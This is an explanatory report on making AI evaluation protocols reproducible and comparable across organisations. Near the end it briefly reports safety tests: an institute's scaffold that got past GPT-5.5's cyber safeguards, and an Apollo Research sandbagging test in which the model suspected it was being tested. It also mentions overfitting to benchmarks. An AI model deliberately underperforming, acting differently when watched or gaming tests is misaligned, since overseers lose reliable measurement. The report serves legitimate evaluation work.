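# Designing AI evaluations that different organisations can run reliably and at scale

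## What an AI evaluation consists of, and who runs it

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks for an AI model, together with the rules for running and scoring them. Each question or task is a test item. In most evaluations of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, a program sends the model a few hundred items, marks the replies and reports the share of right answers. Many writers call a well-known public evaluation a benchmark. Developers publish scores when they release a model, government institutes use them to judge whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and firms consult them before buying a model.

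A model's score also depends on choices such as how to word the request, how long the reply may be and what counts as a right answer. The full set of such choices is the evaluation's protocol. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from public bodies in nine countries and the European Union, lists choices that include which items to use, how to format prompts, how to query the model and how to score its output. Two organisations can both report running the same evaluation even if they made different choices at almost every step.

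### One item from start to finish

Suppose an algebra test contains this item: "A taxi charges 3 dollars to start and 2 dollars per kilometre. Write the fare for x kilometres." The file that holds the question also holds the expected answer, 2x+3.

Organisations running the same evaluation may use different subsets of its items. SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair faults in real software, has 500 items. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many public benchmarks, leaves out 16 items that do not run reliably on its machines and scores models on the other 484, according to its write-up, *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and all 500 for later models.

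The program usually places the question inside a prompt template, which is standard text that surrounds every item. A tutorial in the documentation for *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation program, includes a template for mathematics problems with an instruction to put the result on a last line beginning with the word ANSWER. Another organisation might add a few solved examples or drop the formatting instruction.

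The prompt then goes to a particular version of a model on a particular host, the company whose computers run it. Published labels can leave the version unclear. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that appears in different sources as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that the same model can also have materially different capabilities on different hosts. One host may accept shorter inputs than another, or may store the model's internal numbers at lower precision to save memory (quantisation). The second organisation might choose such a host because it is cheaper.

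Inference settings control how the model produces its reply. Temperature sets how randomly the model chooses each word. Replies still vary somewhat at temperature zero, partly because of how hosts batch requests. An output limit caps the reply's length. Reasoning effort sets how much reasoning the model does before it answers, and more effort generally raises both the score and the cost. An organisation with little money might choose low effort, or an output limit so low that some replies are cut off before the answer line.

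The taxi question needs no tools, but an evaluator could let the model run Python code or search the web. On harder questions, these tools would change what the test measures. A model with tools also needs a scaffold, the code that passes its commands to the tools and returns the results in a loop. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, scaffolds have a huge effect on tests of agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reported that Epoch's diagram of the evaluation process marks two choices as "high impact", the scaffold and the host.

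The model might write two lines of working and end with "ANSWER: 3+2x". The program then has to find the answer in the reply. In the Inspect tutorial, it searches for the answer line and marks the item wrong if there is none. A model that solved the problem but stated the fare in an ordinary sentence would get zero. Another organisation's program could search the whole reply instead.

The extracted text, 3+2x, is right, but it does not match 2x+3 character by character, so a scripted grader (a fixed program that compares the two strings) would mark it wrong. The tutorial instead uses a model grader, a language model prompted to answer yes or no to whether the two expressions are equivalent. The evaluator also has to choose which model does the grading. Inspect uses the model under test by default, so if an evaluator compares two models without changing the default, each model grades its own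 answers and the two scores come from different graders.

Each item receives a score of 1 or 0, and the program averages the scores over all items. If the model attempts each item several times, the evaluator can report the average share of successful attempts, or count an item as solved when at least one of k attempts succeeds, a measure called pass@k. A model with an even chance of succeeding on every attempt would have an average of 50% but a pass@4 score of about 94%.

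### How evaluation software packages the parts

Evaluation software carries out these steps so that each organisation does not have to write its own code. Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) develops with Meridian Labs, divides an evaluation into a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset holds the items, each with an input and a target. The solver produces an answer to each item, and can be a single call to the model or a full agent with tools. The scorer grades the answer. In the taxi example, the dataset contains the question and "2x+3", the solver contains the template and any tools, and the scorer contains the extraction rule and grader. The evaluator names the model separately when starting the run, so the same evaluation can run on models from more than 20 providers.

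Generality Labs' *Inspect Evals* (2026) is a shared library of ready-made versions of well-known evaluations. An evaluator can run any of them on a chosen model with one command. Two organisations that install the same version of the library therefore start from the same items, template and scoring code, though they still have to choose the host and inference settings themselves.

Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, has similar parts. According to the foundation's *Components of Moonshot*, a connector links the software to a model or a finished application, and a connector endpoint holds settings such as the timeout. A recipe combines datasets, prompt templates and metrics, and a cookbook groups recipes. The foundation's worked example tests whether an application reveals information it should protect. Moonshot sends prompts that the application should refuse, GPT-4o judges whether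 each reply is acceptable, and the software converts the refusal rate into a letter grade. The application in the example scores 50% and gets a C.

A sample recipe in AI Verify Foundation's *Run Moonshot with custom LLM Application* gives an A for scores of 80 to 100, a B for 60 to 79, and so on down to E. Letter grades probably suit the compliance teams and system owners that OECD's *Project Moonshot* page lists among the intended users. But they are a poor basis for comparing one organisation's result with another's, because scores of 79 and 80 get different grades while 60 and 79 get the same one.

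Inspect writes a log for every evaluation it runs. The table shows how the steps of the taxi example appear in that log, using the fields described on the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.log* reference page.

| Step | Place in Inspect | What the log keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Dataset | Dataset name and location, item identifiers, each input and target |
| Prompt template | Solver | Every solver step with its parameters |
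| Model version and host | Named at the start of the run | Model name, and the web address if the evaluator changed the default |
| Inference settings | Run configuration | Generation settings; limits on tokens, messages, time and cost |
| Tools | Solver and sandbox (an isolated computer environment) | Sandbox type, and the events of each attempt in order |
| Extraction and grader | Scorer | Scorer names and settings, the full reply, the score for each item |
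| Average | Metrics | Final figures, attempts per item, the rule for combining attempts |

The log also records the exact version of the evaluation code, whether that code included changes not saved to its history, and the versions of installed software packages. By default, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files* page, Inspect saves the raw exchange with the host only for the first few calls and for errors. When the model runs on another company's computers, Inspect receives only the replies, so a log can name the host without showing what precision the host used to run the model.

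### Repeatability, reproducibility and comparability

Metrology, the science of measurement, distinguishes repeatability from reproducibility. The US standards agency NIST (1994) defines repeatability as the closeness of results from successive measurements under the same conditions: the same procedure, observer, instrument and location, within a short time. Reproducibility is the closeness of results under changed conditions, and a valid statement of it must specify which conditions changed. For AI evaluations, repeatability is agreement between results when one organisation repeats a test under the same conditions, and reproducibility is agreement when different organisations run the same test.

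An international standard, ISO 5725, puts numbers on the two. In its basic model, which *Bootstrap-based estimation and inference for measurement precision under ISO 5725* (2026) sets out, each result is the sum of a general mean, an offset peculiar to the laboratory and a random error peculiar to the trial. The spread between laboratories then adds to the spread within them:

reproducibility variance = between-laboratory variance + repeatability variance

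Repeatability and reproducibility can differ widely. Suppose two laboratories each run model M three times on the same 100 items. Laboratory A gets 71, 72 and 71. Laboratory B gets 58, 59 and 58, because its program rejects any reply without an answer line. Each laboratory's results are highly repeatable, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. Across the two laboratories, the ISO formula gives a standard deviation of about 9 points (a crude estimate from only two laboratories), so the result is not reproducible.

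Two scores are comparable if the difference between them can be read as a difference between the models. Suppose laboratory B also tests model N and gets 63, 62 and 63, about 4 points higher than its scores for M. A reader who compares B's score of 63 for N with A's score of 71 for M will instead conclude that M is ahead by 8 points.

Agreement between laboratories would not be enough to fix this. If A adopted B's program, both would score M at about 58, and the result would be reproducible. But N might still lead only because it follows the formatting instruction better.

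Writers on AI also use these terms in other ways. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) adopts the Association for Computing Machinery's definitions, under which a different team reproduces a computational result using the original authors' materials and replicates it using its own. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), which tested the two models on questions about bird flu, uses reproducibility to mean agreement between one model's answers to reworded versions of the same question. GPT-5 averaged 0.962 on that measure and 0.932 on repeats of an identical prompt. Under the ISO model, reproducibility could never be better than repeatability, because reproducibility variance includes repeatability variance, so the paper's figures do not measure whether two organisations would agree.

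### Who runs evaluations, and what they need from a score

Developers test their own models more often than anyone else, and with the fullest access. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the company reports benchmark results with each release to track progress, and that flawed tests can distort its research priorities and its safety cases, the arguments that a system is safe enough to release. A developer therefore needs scores it can compare with those of its earlier models, and changing the protocol between releases can make that comparison unreliable.

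Any other body that tests a model is a third-party evaluator, and some of these are government institutes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) gives several reasons for their work, including checking companies' claims without a conflict of interest and warning governments of emerging risks. The institute wants to know what a capable, motivated person could get a model to do, which a score under default settings may understate. It also judged the science too immature for its tests to certify a system as safe. Nonprofit evaluators such as METR, which specialises in testing agents, do similar work without a government's powers or access to classified information. Their results need to hold up if the developer disputes them.

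Benchmark operators run the same tests on many companies' models and publish the results side by side. Epoch AI does this using Inspect, with consistent and documented settings, so that researchers and policymakers can see how well the best models perform. Public bodies can also take this role. NIST, for example, has announced a programme in which it supplies common data, metrics and scoring.

Buyers may run no tests themselves and rely on other organisations' results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) names business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the readers of evaluation reports. They need to know which model suits their particular use, rather than which is best overall. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the example of a firm that wants AI to screen job applicants. The firm may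 care most about not missing strong candidates or about filtering out unqualified ones, and a single accuracy figure doesn't measure either separately.

Readers can rarely check one organisation's result against another's. Reuel and colleagues collected about 100,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and they found a score from only one party for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs.

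There are three main views on how to make scores from different organisations comparable. One is that everyone should follow a single fixed procedure, so that only the model varies. Another is that evaluators should adapt prompts, tools and settings to each model, a practice called elicitation, because a procedure that suits one model can understate what another can do. The third is that organisations should be free to test as they like but should record every run in a common format, so that readers can tell which scores are comparable.

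## The case for one fixed procedure

People who want one fixed procedure argue that a score depends on both the model and the protocol, so when two organisations use different protocols, a reader can't tell how much of the gap between their scores comes from the models. They want everyone to follow the same written protocol for each evaluation. Few readers look up how a developer got its score. Most compare a new score with the previous one and conclude that models have improved, so scores have to be comparable without checking the method behind each one.

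Machine translation has had the same problem. Researchers score translation programs with BLEU, which measures how many of the short word sequences in a translation also appear in human reference translations. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), a paper on tools for checking language models, reports an earlier finding by Post that BLEU scores in different publications were not comparable, partly because the programs that computed them split text into words differently and treated capital letters differently. Procedures for evaluating a modern language model can diverge in many more places than a formula like BLEU, because they also involve prompts, settings, tools and often a model grader.

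### How three developers reported SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test with 500 items, shows how much procedures for the same test can differ. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented it as a more reliable way to measure models than SWE-bench, the older test from which its human-checked items were drawn. Three developers then reported scores from it under different conditions.

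| Model | Items | Runs averaged | Other choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 477 | 4 | One attempt per item in each run |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 500 | 5 | Reasoning apparently off |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | 25 | Reasoning on |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 500 | 5 | Default sampling, maximum reasoning effort |
| Gemini 3 | Apparently all 500 | 10 | Command line, file tool and a tool for submitting the answer |

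Anthropic changed its procedure several times. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 items and gave the model a command line, a file editor and a planning tool. For Claude 4, it removed the planning tool and switched reasoning off, and it seems to have kept that set-up until Opus 4.5. OpenAI was more consistent, but its set of 477 items differed from those its competitors used.

Of these differences, the number of runs probably matters least. Averages over 5 runs and over 25 runs estimate the same quantity, but using 25 cuts the error from random variation between runs by more than half.

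The choice of items matters more, though its effect is limited. Suppose a model solves 382 of OpenAI's 477 items, a score of 80.1%. On the full set of 500, it would score 76.4% if it solved none of the other 23 and 81.0% if it solved all of them. A two-point lead for one company's model could therefore come entirely from the choice of items.

Tools and reasoning have no such limit, because they can change how the model does on every item.

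The same thing has happened with other tests. On AIME, a mathematics competition for school pupils, OpenAI gave o1 64 attempts at each problem and scored the most common answer. It used 8 attempts for o3, and by GPT-5 it had apparently dropped this vote and given the model tools. The number of attempts matters more here than on SWE-bench Verified, because a vote over 64 attempts measures something different from a vote over 8.

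Much of this has ordinary causes. A company may plan ten runs, lose some to a computer fault and publish an average of the rest to avoid delaying the launch. Supporters of a fixed procedure accept that explanation but think it is a reason to settle the rules before launch week.

### What a full specification has to fix

A protocol that everyone could follow would have to settle at least the following.

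| Choice | What the specification states |
|---|---|
| Items | Version of the dataset, and the identifier of every item in use |
| Prompts | Full text of the instructions and template, with any solved examples |
| Model and settings | Exact model version, host, temperature, reasoning effort, output limit |
| Tools | Each tool, the version of the scaffold, and whether the model can reach the internet |
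| Budget | Maximum tokens, steps, time and money for each attempt |
| Runs | Number of attempts at each item, and how to combine them |
| Grader | The script, or the grading model's version with its prompt and rubric |
| Failed runs | Which faults justify a repeat, and how to count attempts that never finish |

Tools need the most detailed rules. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that NIST, the US standards agency, considers internet access an especially important choice, because a model that can search the web may find the answers there. In its advice on cheating by agents, NIST suggests that evaluators agree on what an agent may and may not use for each benchmark. Otherwise, an evaluator who bans web search will get lower scores than one who left it on without considering it.

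The specification can't give every model an equal budget in tokens, text and money all at once. A token is a short piece of text, and developers differ in how their models split text into tokens and in what they charge per token. If every model gets the same number of tokens, some will get more text or cost more than others. The specification's writers therefore have to decide which of the three matters for the purpose of the test.

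People often forget to set a rule for scoring failed runs. Suppose a model attempts 500 items and solves 350, but the sandbox never started on 20 of the others. Counting those 20 as failures gives a score of 70%, and leaving them out gives 72.9%. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that a failure can come from an ambiguous task or broken surrounding code and have nothing to do with the model's ability. Either rule is defensible, but an evaluator who chooses after seeing the results can pick the more flattering one.

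Preregistration, which many research fields use, is a way to prevent this. Evaluators document and approve their experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they start work on the model, according to the glossary of *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, best-practice guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

### Versions and incomparable scores

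Any specification will need corrections, so each edition needs a label. The Network recommends a consistent scheme such as semantic versioning, a software convention that gives each release three numbers. In version 2.1.3, 2 is the major version, 1 is the minor version and 3 is the patch. A new major version means the evaluation's design has changed significantly, a new minor version means additions or adjustments, and a new patch means a bug fix.

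Users can usually install a software patch without worry, but a patch to an evaluation can change the scores. In the earlier example, laboratory B gave model M about 58 because its program rejected any reply without an answer line. If B decided that this was a bug and fixed it, M's score could rise to 71 although the model hadn't changed, and a chart of the two scores would appear to show progress.

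Publishers therefore need to mark scores from different versions as incomparable unless someone has checked that they agree by running the same models on both. If models P and Q score 60 and 70 on version 1 but 66 and 72 on version 2, P has gained six points and Q only two, so adding the same number of points to every old score won't convert them. The publisher has to rerun every model it wants in the new table, which isn't always possible because developers retire old models. If nobody can run a model any more, its score can be compared only with others from the old version.

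A shared version number usually doesn't specify the host or the inference settings, as with the Inspect Evals library. A fixed procedure works only if the numbered specification also includes them.

### Crash tests and audited accounts

Supporters of a fixed procedure cite Euro NCAP, which has published independent crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Testing is voluntary, but manufacturers take part because a good rating helps sell cars. They complained at first that the tests were too severe for any car to earn the top rating, but Volvo earned it five months later. Euro NCAP has revised its tests many times since. It documents each change and tells readers not to compare ratings from different periods.

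The crash-test analogy works well for revising the test, and it shows that companies will accept a common test if buyers care about the result. It works less well once everyone knows the test. Strengthening a car for a known type of crash also protects passengers in real crashes of that type, but memorising the answers to known test items doesn't make a model more useful. A crash barrier is also the same for every car, whereas the wording of a prompt can suit one model better than another. Supporters partly concede this last point, and some would let a company ask for a second run with its own tools, as long as the tester publishes both scores.

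The other common comparison is with company accounts. The United States developed generally accepted accounting principles after the Great Depression, and in 2002, after further corporate scandals, it set up a board to oversee auditors. The problem was much the same as in AI evaluation, with companies reporting their own figures by their own methods, so that outsiders couldn't compare them.

But accounting rules allow some choice of procedure. A company can choose between several ways of valuing its stock of goods, for example, provided that it discloses the choice. The company prepares its own accounts, and an auditor checks them. This is closer to letting organisations test as they like, with a standard record and an outside check, than to requiring one fixed protocol.

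Listed companies also have to publish audited accounts by law, while most guidance on AI evaluation is voluntary. Voluntary guidance could become a problem if more people rely on the scores. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) observed that evaluation results increasingly feed into certification, regulatory compliance and insurance, and asked NIST to address evaluations for certification.

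### What official guidance standardises and what it leaves open

The Box Commons was commenting on the first public draft of NIST's AI 800-2, the most detailed official text so far. The draft describes voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations of language models. NIST released it on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The Network was still citing this draft when it completed its own guidance in July.

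AI 800-2 covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. It asks evaluators to document their protocol settings, state the uncertainty in their results and qualify their claims, but it doesn't specify which settings to use. Its principles for designing a protocol include comparability, realism, cost control and getting the best performance out of the model, and these can conflict. For example, a prompt that brings out one model's best performance may be a poor basis for comparing it with another.

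For example, the NIST draft lets evaluators choose the number of runs to balance cost against uncertainty. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, because two models with the same average score can behave very differently: one may fail on the same items every time, which lets a user plan around the failures, while the other fails on different items in each run. The Princeton researchers use five runs per task. If NIST adopted a similar minimum, it would bring the draft closer to a fixed procedure.

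The Network's guidance builds on the NIST draft and is firmer about scoring. It says scores should always be comparable, so everyone should use the same criteria, rubrics and graders. It recommends fixing the prompts and settings that produce the answers more or less strictly depending on the evaluation's purpose. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do may need to adapt the prompt, because a prompt that doesn't suit the model reveals little about its ability. The guidance also recommends tuning prompts on different items from those used for the final score.

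This compromise seems sensible, but it gives up much of what supporters of a fixed procedure want. Two organisations can follow the guidance and still use different prompts, reasoning effort and numbers of runs. The guidance also leaves out agents, the design of new evaluations and the interpretation of results. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Network's next best practices will focus particularly on agents.

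The Network's members have not settled how flexible report templates should be either. They left that question open at an earlier meeting in San Diego, though they agreed that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to replicate the results. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises the meeting.

European rules are more enforceable. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can choose another way to comply, but the Commission can enforce the Act's rules for these models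 from 2 August 2026.

Appendix 3 of the Code's safety chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the results are as accurate as possible in the test setting and free from flaws in method. External validity means they fairly indicate how the model behaves outside the test. Reproducibility means others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A developer can show reproducibility by having an independent party reproduce the results, or by securely giving the EU's AI Office enough of the data, code and documentation.

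Each developer only has to make its own protocol reproducible, so two developers can use different ones. The Code even makes their protocols more likely to differ, because Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists some of the methods this covers, including changing scaffolds, tools and prompts and training the model further.

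One of the Code's provisions, though, depends on comparable scores. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if, among other conditions, its benchmark scores are no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that a model with this status can be exempt from testing by independent external evaluators. Suppose the reference model scored 62% with a planning tool and the new model scores 61% without one. The new model meets the condition, but it might have scored 66% with the same tool. The Code does ask developers to allow a safety margin for measurement error, and its elicitation rule would count against a deliberately weak test. Requiring the same protocol for both models would be simpler.

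Formal international standards are unlikely to close these gaps soon. NIST (2025) published an outline for a "zero draft" on AI testing, a proposal that NIST hands to a standards body, which will probably change it further. The draft is meant to fit with current and future standards from ISO and the IEC, two international standards bodies with a joint subcommittee on AI called SC 42. It is an overall framework to help people design tests for particular systems, so it wouldn't set the protocol for any one evaluation. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes a parallel effort, the Appia Foundation, which the company helped to found and which plans to turn international standards into practical criteria for assessment.

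The closest thing to an official fixed procedure is the AI Technology Evaluation programme, a testing service that NIST (2026) launched in July. Developers submit their models, and NIST tests them all on the same hidden data. Because NIST runs every test, nobody has to persuade other laboratories to follow the protocol. The programme is still small, having started with three tests and results from a single model, but NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* lists quantum science, genomics and public safety as the first subjects.

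Two weeks later, NIST published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design assessments around their own needs. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts it with one-size-fits-all tests. The two projects are compatible because they serve different purposes. A common test is better for finding out which of two models reads genomic data more accurately. A hospital that wants to know whether a system will work with its own staff and records needs its own test, and can accept that its scores won't be comparable with anyone else's.

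### When a fixed test becomes a target or goes stale

Critics object that developers can train on tasks similar to those in a fixed public test, or adjust their models until the score rises, so the score may improve faster than the ability it is meant to measure. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds such tests, told FedScoop in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models overfit to widely distributed tests. Fenkell's company sells an alternative, but developers have reported the same problem. OpenAI has stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because they increasingly depended on how much of the test a model had seen in training, according to its post *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*.

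A common procedure makes scores easier to compare, but it doesn't correct faulty test items. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks were broken. If every developer had run SWE-bench Pro under one strict protocol, their results might have agreed closely and still been wrong in the same way.

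Supporters reply that a standard method can still be updated. Maintainers can repair faulty items, replace those that have become too easy, publish a new version with a list of the changes and rerun older models on it. This addresses the complaint about staleness fairly well, although every major version breaks the continuity of the record. It addresses the complaint about targets less well, because developers can start training towards the new version as soon as it is public. Hidden items, like those in NIST's programme, give more protection against this.

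Revision also gives power to whoever carries it out. Reiter (2025), a critic of how companies treat leaderboards, thought the changes in SWE-bench Verified made sense and addressed real problems in the original test, but suspected that OpenAI had chosen, from many possible fixes, the one that favoured its own models. Reiter offers no direct evidence for this. Publishing a list of changes wouldn't settle the question, because the list wouldn't show how each model would have scored under the alternatives. The maintainers could run several models on each candidate version before choosing one and publish all the results, or a body with no model of its own in the comparison could make the revisions.

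## The case for adapting the test to each model

Critics of a fixed procedure argue that identical conditions can be unfair. Developers train their models to work with particular prompts, tools and scaffolds, so a common set-up may suit one company's model better than another's. They worry most about safety tests, because a low score from an unsuitable set-up could lead a developer or a government to believe that a dangerous model is harmless. The critics therefore favour elicitation, which adapts the protocol to each model.

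### When identical conditions mislead

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the nonprofit ARC Prize, shows how using the same set-up for every model can hold a model back. The model plays simple two-dimensional games and has to work out the rules without instructions. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players. ARC Prize originally gave every model the same plain scaffold because, as The Decoder reported, it wanted to measure the model's intelligence and not that of the people who build systems around it.

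In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its GPT-5.6 Sol had scored so poorly on the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the scaffold. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and, when a conversation gets too long, to continue from a summary, which it calls compaction. With retained reasoning and compaction both switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

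ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet accepted part of the complaint. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he still ruled out scaffolds built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings open to every customer. ARC Prize now uses two scaffolds, the standard one and an adapted one with the developer's own features for managing long conversations. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize figures showing that in November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard scaffold and 100% on the adapted one. The adapted run cost $4,100, compared with $24,200 for the standard run.

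The scaffold can also change how much other settings matter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for an earlier version of Astra at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Adapted scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
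| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Moving from low to maximum effort added 45 points on the standard scaffold but made almost no difference on the adapted one. Maximum effort was the cheapest setting on both scaffolds, although more effort usually costs more. The saving probably came from better planning, which lets a model finish in fewer moves.

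Changing the scaffold can even reverse the ranking of two models. CORE-Bench Hard tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code. Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) team built a standard scaffold for it, called CORE-Agent, so that the team could swap models in and out. Researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran several Claude models with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. The HAL team checked the results and published them in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* in December 2025.

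| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

On the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, the older Opus 4.1 beats Opus 4.5 by nine points when both use CORE-Agent, but trails it by 36 when both use Claude Code. Each result comes from a single run of 45 tasks. Opus 4.1 solved four fewer tasks with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent, which could be chance, but Opus 4.5 solved 16 more, which is much harder to explain that way.

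The HAL team wasn't sure of the cause. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. The team had assumed that one scaffold would work for all models, but said this might no longer be true.

Sometimes the scaffold affects cost and speed but not accuracy. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that on CocoaBench, another test of agents, GPT-5.4 was equally accurate with the Codex and OpenClaw scaffolds, but Codex was cheaper and faster.

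### Why underestimates matter in safety tests

A firm that underestimates a model may buy a worse one. A developer that underestimates a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks may release it without adequate safeguards. Attackers don't have to follow the evaluator's protocol and can choose whatever prompts and tools work best.

The number of tokens an evaluator allows can matter as much as the scaffold. The UK AI Security Institute tested agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. In such cases, OpenAI wants evaluators to state that the score is a lower bound.

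OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success when a model can try repeatedly. Suppose an agent succeeds in 5% of attempts and each attempt costs $200. It needs 20 attempts on average, so a success costs about $4,000. Plenty of criminal groups could afford that, even though a 5% success rate may look reassuring.

The same reasoning applies to tests of safeguards, where the evaluator adapts the attack. The institute's experts used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to build a custom scaffold for attacking GPT-5.5's safeguards. The scaffold reused one method of bypassing them across many requests and turns of conversation, and the method worked on all the malicious cyber requests that OpenAI had supplied. Testing the safeguards with simple prompts alone could have made them look stronger than they were. An evaluator can also make safeguards look too weak by assuming an attacker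 with far more money than any likely one, so OpenAI advises matching the test to a particular kind of attacker.

Better tools won't help if a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies deception by AI, led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might cause its developer to remove some of its abilities or cancel its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these attempts its reasoning showed signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with none in the control condition. The correct answers are reassuring, though a model that suspects a test may behave differently when it doesn't suspect one.

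### What OpenAI asks of outside evaluators

In its May 2026 playbook for third-party evaluators of advanced models, OpenAI asks them to decide first what claim a test should support, then choose a set-up that suits that claim.

| Claim | Set-up | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest scaffold, tools and budget that a capable user could reasonably use | The set-up and why it is a fair basis for the claim, any elicitation guidance, and the tokens, cost and time |
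| One model is better than another | The same items, scoring and budget, with either one shared scaffold or a fixed set chosen in advance | The items, tools, scaffold, scoring and budget, the cost, and known limitations |
| Safeguards withstand a certain kind of attacker | The strongest credible attack by that attacker | The safeguards in place, the method of attack, the scaffold and the budget |

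For tests of agents, OpenAI also wants the report to describe how the evaluators checked for anything that could distort the score. They should look for broken items and for models that exploited shortcuts, refused tasks, had seen the answers in training or deliberately underperformed. If they found any of these, they should explain how they changed the score.

OpenAI accepts fixed conditions for comparisons between models. It praises METR's estimates of the longest tasks an agent can complete at a given level of reliability, where length is the time a person would need. METR uses the same tasks and scoring for every model in a batch, with a small set of reusable scaffolds. When it expanded its set of tasks and moved to Inspect, it retested models under the new conditions.

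OpenAI asks evaluators to run its own models in Codex at least once, which makes sense because many customers use them that way. Its suggestion to use the open-source version of Codex as a shared scaffold for comparing different companies' models is more debatable. The CORE-Bench results are a reason for caution, because a model trained to work with Claude Code could do worse in Codex for reasons that have little to do with its ability. Testing every model in scaffolds from several developers would be fairer but would cost more.

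Good elicitation also depends on the developer's help. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave the evaluators a guide to setting up Codex, access to the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version of the model, presumably one without the usual safeguards. An evaluator without that help would probably have elicited weaker performance from the model.

### Elicitation step by step

Adapting a protocol involves trial and error, and an evaluator who does it carelessly can overestimate a model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends dividing the items into three separate sets.

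The evaluator first tries the test on two to five items and reads each reply in full to see whether the model is refusing, misunderstanding the instructions or reaching the token limit before it answers. This is also a good time to check that the results roughly match published scores, because a large gap could mean the host is running a degraded copy of the model.

The evaluator then tunes the settings on about 70% to 80% of the items. They change the prompt, the reasoning effort or another setting, run the items again and keep whatever works. Another language model can suggest new prompts. The Network asks evaluators to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results, even for settings they later abandon.

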